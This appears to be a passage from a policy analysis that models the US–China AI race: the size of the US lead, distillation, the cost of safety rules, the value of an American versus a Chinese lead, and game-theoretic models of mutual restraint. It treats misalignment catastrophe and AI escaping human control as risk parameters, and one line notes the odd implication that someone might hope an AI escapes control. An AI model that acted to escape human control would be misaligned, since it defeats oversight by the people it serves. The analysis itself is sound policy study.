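Gaps in test scores are harder still to interpret. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. CAISI's results show that the size of the gap can depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent and DeepSeek's model 97 on a set of olympiad-style maths problems, but they scored 78 and 44 on rewriting programs in a different programming language. A test can't measure the difference between two models once both can solve nearly everything in it.

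A different problem is *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers to its questions. This is legitimate when the other model's owner allows it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think-tank, calls the unauthorized kind *adversarial distillation*. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate that Anthropic had investigated and found DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million unauthorized exchanges.

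The IFP estimates that, on past trends, a 16-fold advantage in computing power should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens it by about 6.5 months, which leaves roughly the gap that Epoch observes. ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following is larger, because a laboratory a few months behind can also buy training data cheaply once the data is no longer new, and use techniques that others have already proved. If so, the seven-month gap shows how far behind Chinese models are but is weak evidence of how fast they would improve with nobody to follow.

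Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that answers from a frontier model give a new one a good start at reasoning, but thinks the effect is oversold and that Chinese progress would continue without it. The next year should provide some evidence. Anthropic says new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If Beren is right, these defences should not widen the gap much. But Washington restricted rented chips at about the same time, which could also widen the gap and make the effect of the defences hard to isolate.

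Theft could make the lead smaller than any test shows. A model's *weights* are the numbers that store what it has learned, and a thief who copied them would have the model itself. Parrack doubts that American laboratories are on course to keep out a foreign government, and argues that nobody can rely on the lead until they are. But public comparisons can also understate the lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead to account for this.

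### From months to a chance of leading

A lead of eight months is a fair summary of these figures. Amodei's rule, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, would then allow a three-month slowdown but not a twelve-month one. But the relevant lead is the one on the day AGI arrives, and theft, new chip controls or a discovery could make it larger or smaller than today's.

Suppose the lead at AGI follows a bell curve centred on the expected lead, with a standard deviation of 6.25 months, so that the actual lead has about a two-in-three chance of being within 6.25 months of the expected one. Without a slowdown, the expected lead is eight months, or 1.28 standard deviations above zero, so the United States has a 90 per cent chance of leading, as in the base case. A three-month slowdown cuts the expected lead to five months, and a twelve-month slowdown leaves the United States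 an expected four months behind.

That assumes China continues at full speed. If Chinese laboratories depend on American ones, they will slow down when the American ones do, whether or not Beijing wants them to. The table also shows what happens if Chinese laboratories lose half a month for each month that American laboratories give up.

| Unilateral slowdown | q if China's pace is unaffected | q if China loses half as much time |
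|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Three months | 79% | 85% |
| Twelve months | 26% | 63% |

The three-month slowdown lowers America's chance of staying ahead by 5 to 11 percentage points, and the twelve-month one lowers it by 27 to 64. If that chance falls to 26 per cent, restraint would score below racing in the base case even if it removed all misalignment risk. If it falls only to 63 per cent, restraint might still be worth it. So how much Chinese laboratories depend on American ones matters a great deal for a long slowdown but only modestly for a short one.

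The base case's 70 per cent corresponds to a US slowdown of a little under five months if China's pace is unaffected, or a little over nine months if China loses half as much time as the US.

The spread of the curve is also an assumption. If the standard deviation were three months instead of 6.25, and China's progress were unaffected, the United States would have a 95 per cent chance of still leading after a three-month slowdown and a 9 per cent chance after a twelve-month one. A narrower spread makes a slowdown safer if it is shorter than the expected lead and riskier if it is longer.

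If the United States fell behind, its advantage in computing power might let it recover. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast when the two sides' models are equally good. At that rate, a country four months behind would gain 0.9 months on its rival each month and catch up in about four and a half months. But if American research were that much faster, the American lead should have grown steadily since 2023. It has stayed at around seven months, probably because Chinese companies can follow American ones. The United States could follow too if it were behind, especially while Chinese companies publish their models' weights, but Beijing could stop them from publishing once China was ahead. The United States would also fail to recover in time if AGI arrived while it was catching up.

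Parrack also argues that slowing down may lose less time than it appears to, because hurrying also causes delays. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release. If a three-month slowdown prevented a one-month stoppage, it would reduce the lead by only two months.

### What safety rules cost

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has estimated the cost of the rules that safety advocates were proposing. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results. He estimates that the tests would cost about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of what it might cost to train GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to perhaps 1 per cent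 of the training cost. He adds another 1 per cent for the next round of proposals, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

That 2 per cent reduces the tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. Alexander equates the tenfold advantage with one to two years of progress. If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the rules would shorten the American lead by three to six days. On the bell curve above, that lowers *q* by less than one percentage point.

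This conclusion would hold even if his figure were much too low. If the rules raised costs by 10 per cent, the United States would lose 15 to 30 days of its lead. Rules that doubled the cost of training would use up four to seven months, which is most of the present lead in models. Selling China advanced chips would do more damage. Alexander cites an IFP estimate that it could reduce the American advantage in computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same conversion, that would be a loss of eight to 17 months, about 80 times the loss from the safety rules at his original figure. Some rules may even protect the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they secure their weights, and chips that transmit their location would be harder to smuggle.

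A rule forbidding a laboratory to start its next training run for six months would add little to the laboratory's costs, but if China carried on, it would use up six months of the lead, some 30 to 60 times as much as Alexander's rules would. A full year's pause would use up more than the whole measured lead. Alexander does not claim otherwise, and notes that most people who want a pause want it by treaty, with China included. His calculation is a reply to people who oppose testing and disclosure rules because of China, and has no bearing on the restraint that Amodei or Ansari wants.

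A cap on computing power falls between the two. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power amounts to a 13-month lead, each halving of American computing power shortens that lead by about 3.25 months. A government could therefore halve the computing power its laboratories use for research and lose about as much of the lead as in the three-month slowdown.

### Large and small leads

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so every month counts. A slowdown does lower *q* more when the lead is small. Slowing down for three months would lower *q* from 99 to 98 per cent if the expected lead were 16 months, but from 63 to 44 per cent if it were two months.

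The same numbers are also a problem for supporters of racing. With a two-month lead, racing carries all its added risk of misalignment and still leaves China a 37 per cent chance of leading. With a 16-month lead, the United States could spend several months on safety work and lose very little. Supporters who believe that American AI is far ahead therefore need some other reason to say it cannot spare three months.

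This is why some supporters of restraint also want to hold China back. Anthropic calls for tighter controls on chips and distillation, which it hopes would give democracies a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a close race. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies these measures would hurt, but its motives don't affect the reasoning, which depends on someone eventually using the lead for safety.

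### Losing Taiwan's factories

The United States has barred TSMC from selling advanced chips to China since 2022. The AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* gives this as the main reason to expect China to stay behind. The United States therefore relies on TSMC's factories more than China does, and would lose more if a war destroyed them.

The damage would be gradual, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one when the factories stop. If the United States then added none and China doubled its stock every year with chips it made itself, the ratio would fall to 4.5 to one after a year and 2.25 to one after two, and the countries would be level after a little over three. At 3.25 months of lead lost per halving, the United States would lose about six and a half months in the first two years.

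Both assumptions probably overstate the loss. American plants would still produce some chips. China would lose supplies too, since its companies train largely on American-designed chips that they stockpiled, smuggled or rented, and TSMC makes those as well. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, but *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware still faced major bottlenecks despite rapid progress. Alexander thinks China needs about a decade to catch up in chip production. A wartime embargo on chipmaking equipment could lengthen that.

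So the loss of the factories would matter little if AGI were a year away and a great deal if it were ten years away. It also makes *q* depend on the chance of war. If a war lowered the American chance of leading by 20 points, a 15 per cent chance of war under racing would reduce *q* by three points, and a 10 per cent chance under restraint would reduce it by two. This would shrink racing's advantage in *q* by about one point.

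### Defensible ranges

An expected lead at AGI of anywhere from five to 12 months is defensible. Theft and the British results on hacking support the lower figure, while unreleased models and the recent controls on chips and distillation support the higher one. The ranges below follow from those two figures and the bell curve. Under unilateral restraint, the lower ends are based on the assumption that China's pace is unaffected, and the upper ends on the assumption that China loses half as much time as the United States.

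| Policy | Defensible q |
|---|---|
| Racing | 79% to 97% |
| Safety rules of the kind Alexander describes | Less than 1 point below racing |
| Unilateral slowdown of three months | 63% to 95% |
| Unilateral slowdown of twelve months | 13% to 83% |
| Mutual slowdown of equal length | About the same as racing |

Combining the top of one row with the bottom of another would be a mistake, because a large lead raises *q* under every policy. The verdict depends on how far *q* drops from racing to restraint, which is between 2 and 16 points for a three-month slowdown and between 14 and 66 for a twelve-month one. The base case's drop of 20 points is too large for a short slowdown and too small for most versions of a year-long one. The last row holds only if China actually slows down as much as the United States.

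## How much worse a Chinese-led outcome would be

In the formula, the value of an American lead depends on the value gap, g, which is 0.4 in the base case. If g were zero, it would not matter who led, and racing would add danger without any benefit.

### What the number means

Suppose AGI is about to arrive, humans will keep control of it, and China will lead. A person can flip a switch that would put the United States in the lead instead, but with some chance of causing a misalignment catastrophe. The person's value gap is the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept to flip the switch.

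| Value gap | Largest acceptable risk of catastrophe | What this implies about a safe Chinese-led future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | It is as good as an American-led one |
| 0.4 | 40% | It loses two-fifths of the value |
| 1 | 100% | It is as bad as humans losing control for good |
| Above 1 | 100%, and gladly | It is worse than a misalignment catastrophe |

Even a gap of 0.4 is a strong claim, because someone who holds it would press the switch at a 39 per cent risk of ending human control for ever. If China were certain to lead, someone who put the gap above 1 ought to hope that its AI escaped human control. They might accept this strange conclusion if they expected a permanent tyranny to inflict suffering on a vast scale. The gap is negative for people who would rather China led.

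The value gap, *g*, covers only worlds in which humans stay in control, so some familiar arguments about China belong elsewhere in the formula. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead: Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily. The first reason affects the risk of misalignment, *m*, and only the second affects *g*. One argument in China's favour is that a party preoccupied with holding power would quickly shut down any AI that threatened to escape. If that is right, it lowers *m* but does not change *g*.

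### An example with the parts separated

The value gap depends on beliefs about whether a lead turns into lasting dominance, what the Chinese leadership would do with that dominance, what the American government or an American company would do with it, and whether anyone could later undo the result.

On a scale where a misalignment catastrophe scores 0 and a future in which people can govern themselves and change course scores 100, suppose a permanent dictatorship scores 20. Suppose also that the country leading the race gains lasting dominance two times in three, and that this dominance ends in permanent dictatorship 90 per cent of the time if the country is China and 25 per cent if it is the United States. The American risk exists because a president, a general or the head of a company might seize control. If nobody dominates, suppose the future scores 100 whichever country led.

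Chinese dominance then scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100, or 28, and American dominance scores 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 100, or 80, a difference of 52 points. Since the chance of dominance is two-thirds, the expected loss is 34.7 points. An American lead scores 86.7 on average (two-thirds of 80 plus one-third of 100), so the loss as a share of that score is 34.7 ÷ 86.7, or 0.4, which is the value gap in the base case. These numbers, too, are only illustrations.

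### Whether a lead brings dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for dominance in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the resulting lead to the one in the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones because its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. He doubts that nuclear weapons would save a country that fell behind, since better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

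At his rate of a century of military progress per decade, an eight-month lead, roughly what the United States has now, would amount to about seven years of military technology, far less than the coalition had. Matching the coalition's advantage would take a lead of two or three years. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months might be enough, but only if AI improves so fast that it goes from human-level to vastly superhuman in that time.

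A Chinese lead would probably be shorter than an American one. Under the bell curve used earlier for the size of the lead, China has a 10% chance of reaching AGI first if the United States races, and its lead in that case averages about three months. Under the base case's version of restraint, a Chinese lead averages about four months. If dominance requires a lead of years, China would probably fall short of it even if it reached AGI first.

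In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that a small lead could grow because each generation of AI helps build the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an AI able to defeat today's armies might not defeat a rival whose own AI is only slightly weaker. Victory might take, say, generation 30 against generation 15, and a follower could steal models or sabotage data centres long before the gap became that wide. So far the evidence supports them, since the American lead has not grown steadily even though American laboratories already use AI to speed up their research.

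Another doubt is whether better AI would be enough for military domination. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei never explains how one leads to the other, since people would still have to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the drones to the battlefield. Aschenbrenner argues that robots would soon do this work and build more robots. But that could take years, and in the meantime a country with more factories could arm itself faster. By Aschenbrenner's account, China has added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. A three-month lead in AI might therefore give China a larger military advantage than the same lead would give the United States.

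Bauschard also asks why anyone should expect governments to control an AI powerful enough to make factories, alliances and armies irrelevant. This is another reason for people who expect dominance to use a high value for m, though it does not refute the case for dominance.

Nuclear deterrence is the strongest reason to doubt that any lead would be decisive because, as James Fearon argues, no country could count on destroying a well-prepared arsenal in one strike. Amodei answers that a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment at which a nuclear response made sense. That seems possible against a small, open society but is harder to imagine against the United States or China, which would be watching for it.

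Amodei adds that AI could entrench autocracy even if nobody dominates, with the world divided into spheres and each government using its own AI against its own people. This danger is serious, but most of it doesn't count towards the value gap. If China reaches AGI eight months after the United States and nobody dominates, its government will have the same tools at home as if it had come first. The harm counts towards the gap only where it depends on which country leads, for example in countries that would copy or buy the leading power's system.

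### What the Chinese leadership would do with dominance

Autocrats have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both think AI could end that dependence. Robots would obey a single leader, software could identify dissidents from their private messages, and lie detectors could expose disloyal officials before they plotted a coup. A dictatorship with these tools might never end, unlike all past ones.

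The record of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) gives some idea of how it would use them. Aschenbrenner points to the detention of about a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the censorship of private messages. Amodei lists the CCP first among dangerous actors because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, from his company Anthropic, similarly describes the CCP as the regime most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarian rule.

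But repression at home is weak evidence of plans to rule the world. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the CCP's intentions, and that it might leave other countries alone. His deeper argument is that he favours freedom because he does not know what the right values are, and a free society can notice and correct its mistakes. This argument does not rely on conquest or on American values being superior.

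This argument matters most to people who care about the distant future. Over the past few centuries, many societies have come to give far more consideration to women, ethnic minorities and animals, usually after long public argument. A government that permanently fixed its official morality might give trillions of people comfortable lives and still prevent further changes like these. On this view, a Chinese-led future could lose most of its possible value even if no one in it were miserable.

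Dictators repress people because they fear losing power, so a party that nobody could overthrow might let people say what they liked. But firmly entrenched regimes have rarely relaxed in this way, and freedom to complain is worth less when complaints cannot change anything. History offers better grounds for hope, since China abandoned much of Mao Zedong's programme within a few years of his death. His successors could do so because he was dead and the party still contained people who disagreed with him. AI could keep a future ruler alive by curing ageing, and could prevent such disagreement within the party by enforcing the ruler's doctrine.

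Chinese officials reject the premise. After Amodei's September essay, a foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and confrontation served nobody's interests, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* (2026). Such statements are weak evidence, because a government would make them whatever it intended. Better evidence comes from an article published at about the same time by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who complained that hostile forces were using AI to threaten China's political system and ideology. A government that sees AI this way is likely to use it to protect the party's rule, which supports a larger gap. The article is weaker evidence of how the party would treat people who did not threaten that rule.

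### What Americans would do with it

A small group would control an American superintelligence: a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment. Katzke and Futerman argue that the capabilities that gave this group a decisive advantage over China would also give it one over the rest of the United States. Courts and voters would then depend on the group's goodwill. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by the United States would be preferable if the country stayed democratic, but they doubt that it would.

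Advocates of American leadership share part of this worry. Amodei's list of dangerous actors puts democratic governments second and AI companies, including his own, fourth. Armies and intelligence agencies have been hard to turn against the public partly because they employ so many people, and AI needs far fewer. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman also names the concentration of power in one person or company as one of the two main risks of AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarizes Amodei's remedy, which is that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic rivals. But the people who would have to obey this rule would also control the means of breaking it.

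*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong post by a citizen of neither country, asks why so many people take American superiority for granted. Several people replied that the United States has independent courts, a free press and many non-profit groups, so the public is more likely to hear of reckless decisions and be able to resist them. They also argued that American voters can change direction every four years, while China might get no such chance before its system became permanent. One sceptic answered that leading AI laboratories publish little in any country.

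How much elections help depends on timing. If somebody's power becomes irreversible two years after AGI, there is only a 50% chance of a presidential election in between, although there will always be a congressional one. If it takes six months, there will usually be no national election in that time. The case for American leadership is therefore weakest if a sudden leap brings dominance within months, which is also when leadership is most valuable.

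The replies also disagree about how widely each country would share the wealth. One person expected China to distribute it more evenly, because American productivity gains have gone largely to the rich. Another pointed out that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls welfarism and prefers investing in industry to supporting households. American policy could change more easily if most voters lost their jobs, provided their votes still counted.

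Racing may make an American dictatorship more likely, because it leaves less time to build safeguards and encourages secrecy. The value gap leaves this out because it compares two countries, not two policies. Suppose that racing raises the chance that American dominance ends in dictatorship from 25 to 35 per cent. American dominance then scores 72 instead of 80, and the average American lead loses about 6 per cent of its value. If the formula applied that loss to racing alone, racing's score in the base case would fall from 0.764 to 0.720, below restraint's 0.745. People who favour racing to protect democracy therefore need some confidence that it won't damage democracy at home.

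### Whether anyone could undo the result

A bad government that lasts 30 years is a much smaller loss than one that lasts forever, at least for people who count future generations. If half of all dictatorships, Chinese or American, eventually gave way to an open society with no lasting harm, a dictatorship would score 60 on average instead of 20, and the value gap would fall from 0.4 to 0.19. The table shows the effect of changing one belief at a time.

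| Change to the example | Value gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| The leader gains dominance one time in five | 0.11 |
| Half of all dictatorships eventually end | 0.19 |
| American dominance leads to dictatorship 60% of the time | 0.24 |
| Permanent dictatorship is as bad as a misalignment catastrophe | 0.52 |
| The leader is certain to gain dominance | 0.65 |

Doubts about whether China would dominate reduce the gap most. People who consider a permanent dictatorship worse than a misalignment catastrophe can still have a gap of 1 or less, because China might lead without dominating, or dominate without becoming a permanent dictatorship. With the other numbers unchanged, the gap would exceed 1 only if a dictatorship scored below −67.

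### Whose losses count

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish between whether racing serves a country's own interest and whether it is good for the world. An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much can depend on this distinction. In the example, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building it if the United States does not. Katzke and Futerman assume that a government cares above all about its country's survival and so counts Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, which in effect makes its value gap 1. The United States therefore faces a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it builds and a 20 per cent chance if it does not, so it builds.

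Now suppose that the technology is the same, but the government counts everyone's interests and puts the value gap at 0.4. Suppose also that Chinese developers would lose control 10 per cent of the time, as American developers would. The expected loss from not building is 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 9.2 per cent. This is slightly less than the 10 per cent loss from building, so the government should hold back.

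The physicist Arthur Compton went much further when faced with the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Anyone who would accept permanent tyranny to avoid a 1 per cent chance of extinction has a value gap below 0.01. Katzke and Futerman call Compton's position extreme, and few governments would adopt it. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also allow that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance.

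From the Chinese government's viewpoint, the gap is negative, and American dominance might look as bad as a catastrophe. Both governments can therefore think losing would be intolerable. The Chinese people's interests may differ from their government's. Amodei thinks they would suffer most from AI-enabled repression, and notes that they have no say in what their government does. Many of them might still prefer a Chinese-led outcome to American dominance.

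If everyone counts equally, most of the weight falls on people who live in neither country, since Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population and Chinese people about 17 per cent. Suppose the gap is 0.8 for Americans, −0.2 for Chinese people and 0.3 for everyone else. The average is then 0.04 × 0.8 − 0.17 × 0.2 + 0.79 × 0.3, or about 0.24, and raising the American figure to 1 would add less than 0.01. For an Indian or a Nigerian, the gap depends on how each power would treat foreigners it no longer needed, and a constitution that protects Americans is only partial evidence of that. Kumari warns that countries outside the contest could lose influence over the rules for AI if the two powers remain dominant.

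### What evidence there is

No survey or experiment measures the value gap directly. An experiment would require AGI to arrive twice, once with each country in the lead. A survey could ask people how large a risk they would take to press the switch described above, but many would answer based on their opinions of China today or of President Trump. Even careful answers would mix predictions about what governments will do with judgements about how bad that would be, and events could disprove only the predictions.

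Evidence can still reduce the uncertainty in some parts of this estimate. Dominance becomes less likely if followers keep catching up while AI does more of the research, and more likely if better models begin to decide battles or defeat well-defended networks. China's use of AI in Xinjiang, and the conditions it attaches to surveillance systems it sells abroad, are evidence of what it would do with more power. For the United States, the best evidence would be whether Congress and the courts can enforce limits on domestic surveillance when a president objects.

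Aschenbrenner offers a precedent for good American behaviour. The United States used its early lead in nuclear technology to offer other countries help with peaceful uses if they promised not to build bombs. This is some evidence that American dominance would be tolerable for others, but the United States could never have disarmed the Soviet Union safely, so its restraint was partly forced.

| Viewpoint | Defensible value gap |
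|---|---|
| Everyone counted equally | 0.05 to 0.85 |
| American national interest | 0.3 to 1 |
| Chinese government's interest | Below 0 |

The ends of the first range come from the example. If the leader gains dominance only one time in five, and American dominance leads to dictatorship 60 per cent of the time, the gap is about 0.05. If dominance is certain and a permanent dictatorship is as bad as a misalignment catastrophe, the gap is about 0.87. The lower half of this range is easier to defend, because a Chinese lead would probably be short and the argument that a short lead would bring dominance depends on an extremely rapid advance in AI. The base case's 0.4 is therefore rather high for someone who counts everyone equally, though it is rather low for someone who counts only Americans.

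## Whether China would hold back too

If the United States slows down and China does too, both countries gain time for safety work and the United States probably stays ahead. If China carries on, the United States loses part of its lead, and a Chinese laboratory in a hurry may build the dangerous system instead. The base case's figures for restraint (a 15 per cent risk of misalignment catastrophe and a 70 per cent chance of an American lead) are averages of these two situations.

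### How likely reciprocation has to be

The table shows one way to split those averages. The chance of war under restraint stays at 10 per cent whatever China does.

| | Misalignment risk (m) | Chance that the United States leads (q) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10% | 85% | 0.843 |
| Only the United States holds back | 20% | 55% | 0.654 |
| The United States races | 20% | 90% | 0.764 |

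Mutual restraint scores 0.843, racing 0.764 and unilateral restraint 0.654. If *r* is the chance that China holds back if the United States does, restraint is worth r × 0.843 + (1 − r) × 0.654. Restraint therefore scores higher than racing only when r is above about 58 per cent.

If China has an even chance of reciprocating, restraint scores 0.748, compared with 0.745 in the base case, even though the average risk and the average chance of leading are the same. The score is higher because m and q now move together. The United States is most likely to lead in the worlds where humans are most likely to stay in control, so its lead does more good.

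The 58 per cent is not a forecast of what China will do if American policy stays as it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one country races, it convinces the other that it must race too. If they are right, China might slow down if America did, even if it would otherwise race.

The table also rests on the rather pessimistic assumption that holding back alone leaves the misalignment risk at 20 per cent. If holding back alone cut the risk to 17 per cent, the break-even chance of reciprocation would fall to about 52 per cent. Models of the race differ mainly on whether one country's caution makes the world safer while its rival races.

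### A dilemma or a matter of trust

Game theory can show when holding back would be in Beijing's interest, though it cannot predict what Beijing will do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two evenly matched countries, exactly one of which will build AGI. The winner gets a payoff of A and the other country gets B. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one without knowing the other's choice. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other has a lower chance of winning, x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the added danger of catastrophe.

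Suppose that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. Two cautious countries can each expect 70. A country that accelerates while the other stays cautious can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 − c, or 82 − c. Cheating therefore gains 12 and costs c, so mutual caution is stable if c is above 12. The general condition is

c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B).

If c is below 12, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each should race whatever the other does. If c is above 12, they are in a *coordination game*, in which each does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, and which one they reach depends on those expectations.

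In this model, a country never does better by holding back alone, however large c is. Against a racing rival, a cautious country can expect 58 − c and a racing one 70 − c. Both countries lose c in either case because the rival has accelerated. They lose it even if the cautious country wins, although Abraham and colleagues assume that a cautious country builds a less risky kind of AGI. Counting the loss even then has some justification, because c also includes war and misuse, which a hurried programme might cause without finishing first. But it makes little sense for misalignment, where the danger comes mainly from the system somebody actually builds.

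Suppose instead that the countries lose c only if the winner accelerated. Racing against a cautious rival is then worth 82 − 0.7c, so mutual caution is stable when c exceeds about 17. Holding back against a racing rival is worth 58 − 0.7c, compared with 70 − c for racing, so a country should hold back even alone when c exceeds 40. This change makes mutual caution slightly harder to sustain, but it gives a sufficiently frightened country a reason to hold back even if its rival races.

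*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes the opposite view, that waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so in its model the size of the disaster has no effect on when a country should deploy AGI. It contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting keeps everyone alive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. If the paper's model of AI is right, there is no point in telling Beijing how terrible a catastrophe would be unless one can also show that Chinese restraint would make it less likely.

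Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing the view that the choice is a prisoner's dilemma. They revise the scores in that game and arrive at a coordination game. They lower the score for a mutual race because it is so dangerous, and the score for racing alone because a lead may not bring dominance. They raise the score for mutual restraint because cooperation would reduce the risks further.

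| Outcome for the United States | Racers' view | After lowering the scores for racing | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the scores for racing isn't enough to change the advice. With the scores in the middle column, racing is as good as holding back if China holds back, and better if China races. So a government with any doubt that China will hold back should still race. Their case for restraint depends on the increase from 3 to 5, which assumes that cooperation would work well once the countries tried it.

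### Choosing more than once

Governments can change course, so Abraham and colleagues add a version in which the countries choose a pace in each round. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn something from less capable AI.

With the earlier numbers and a c of 5, cheating gains 7 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the cheater gains an average of 0.7 a round from AGI. Mutual caution is then stable only if a country that cheats also loses at least 0.78 in earnings in each round without AGI, since 0.9 × 0.78 is about 0.7. If the chance is 50 per cent, the loss has to be at least 7.

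Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. That follows only if caution earns more than racing in the meantime, and at present it probably earns less, because companies with the best models attract customers and investors. A country might then break an agreement for commercial reasons long before AGI was close. When c is large, cooperation is instead easier if AGI is likely to arrive soon. With a c of 20, a country that cheats loses 8 if AGI arrives, so a 50 per cent chance of AGI in each round is enough to outweigh extra earnings of up to 8, while a 10 per cent chance outweighs only 0.89. Two governments that both feared AGI might therefore find it easier to stop when it was close than when it was far off.

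If the two countries face this choice repeatedly, they can also punish cheating. Each can promise to hold back until the other cheats, and to race from then on. The threat works if AGI is far enough away and both countries do better in the meantime by holding back than by racing. But a country can only punish cheating it notices, and if the cheater builds AGI first, there may be no later round to punish it in.

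### When one country is ahead

The RAND model treats the countries as equals, but American AI models are about eight months ahead. Roussel and colleagues allow for a lead. Their scores, as before, are 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −C for a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The competition continues after a pause, because one of the two still builds superintelligence eventually. When technological uncertainty, σ, is small, a slight advantage in capability or speed nearly decides who wins.

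Suppose the winner takes everything (W is 1), σ is 0.1 and the two states are level. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when C is above 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. If its rival races, it should pause only when C is above 8.9, because pausing alone cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent.

If one state has a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale of capability and both make the same choice, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time, close to the base case's 90 per cent. The leader's threshold for pausing alongside its rival falls below 0, so it always pauses if its rival does, and its threshold for pausing alone falls to 1.4. The follower's thresholds rise to 3.6 for pausing alongside the leader and 16.4 for pausing alone.

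Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "strategic worlds". In *Preemption*, both states race because each fears the other's victory more than it fears catastrophe. In *Trust*, both would rather pause together than race, but each will race if it expects the other to. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause. The thresholds above put the worlds in these ranges:

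| World | C if the states are level | C if one leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Once C is above 1.4, the leader will pause whatever it expects its rival to do, so it does not need to trust the rival. The follower still has to be persuaded to pause, because its chance of winning is 12 per cent if both pause but 38 per cent if it races while the leader pauses.

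The earlier conversion, W ÷ (1 + C), turns these thresholds into value gaps. With a lead of 0.2, the leader should pause even alone if its gap is below about 0.43. The follower should join the pause only if its own gap is below about 0.22. If the United States and China both had the base case's gap of 0.4, the result would be Subversion, with the United States pausing and China racing. The American debate is about how bad a Chinese-led world would be, but China's response depends on how bad its leaders think an American-led world would be.

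Chinese leaders might think losing less bad if the loser kept more. When W falls from 1 to 0.7, the follower's threshold for joining a pause falls from 3.6 to 2.2. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI, or to leave the Chinese government in place, could therefore partly substitute for persuading Beijing that AI is dangerous. Uncertainty also helps, because extra speed then adds less to a state's chance of winning. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the thresholds for two evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

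Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month halt, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. China signed the declaration, but the letter and the polls are mostly evidence about the West. Some of the political progress they cite has also been undone, since Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety in January 2025. China, as the follower, is the harder state to persuade, so evidence about its leaders' fears would be more useful than another American poll.

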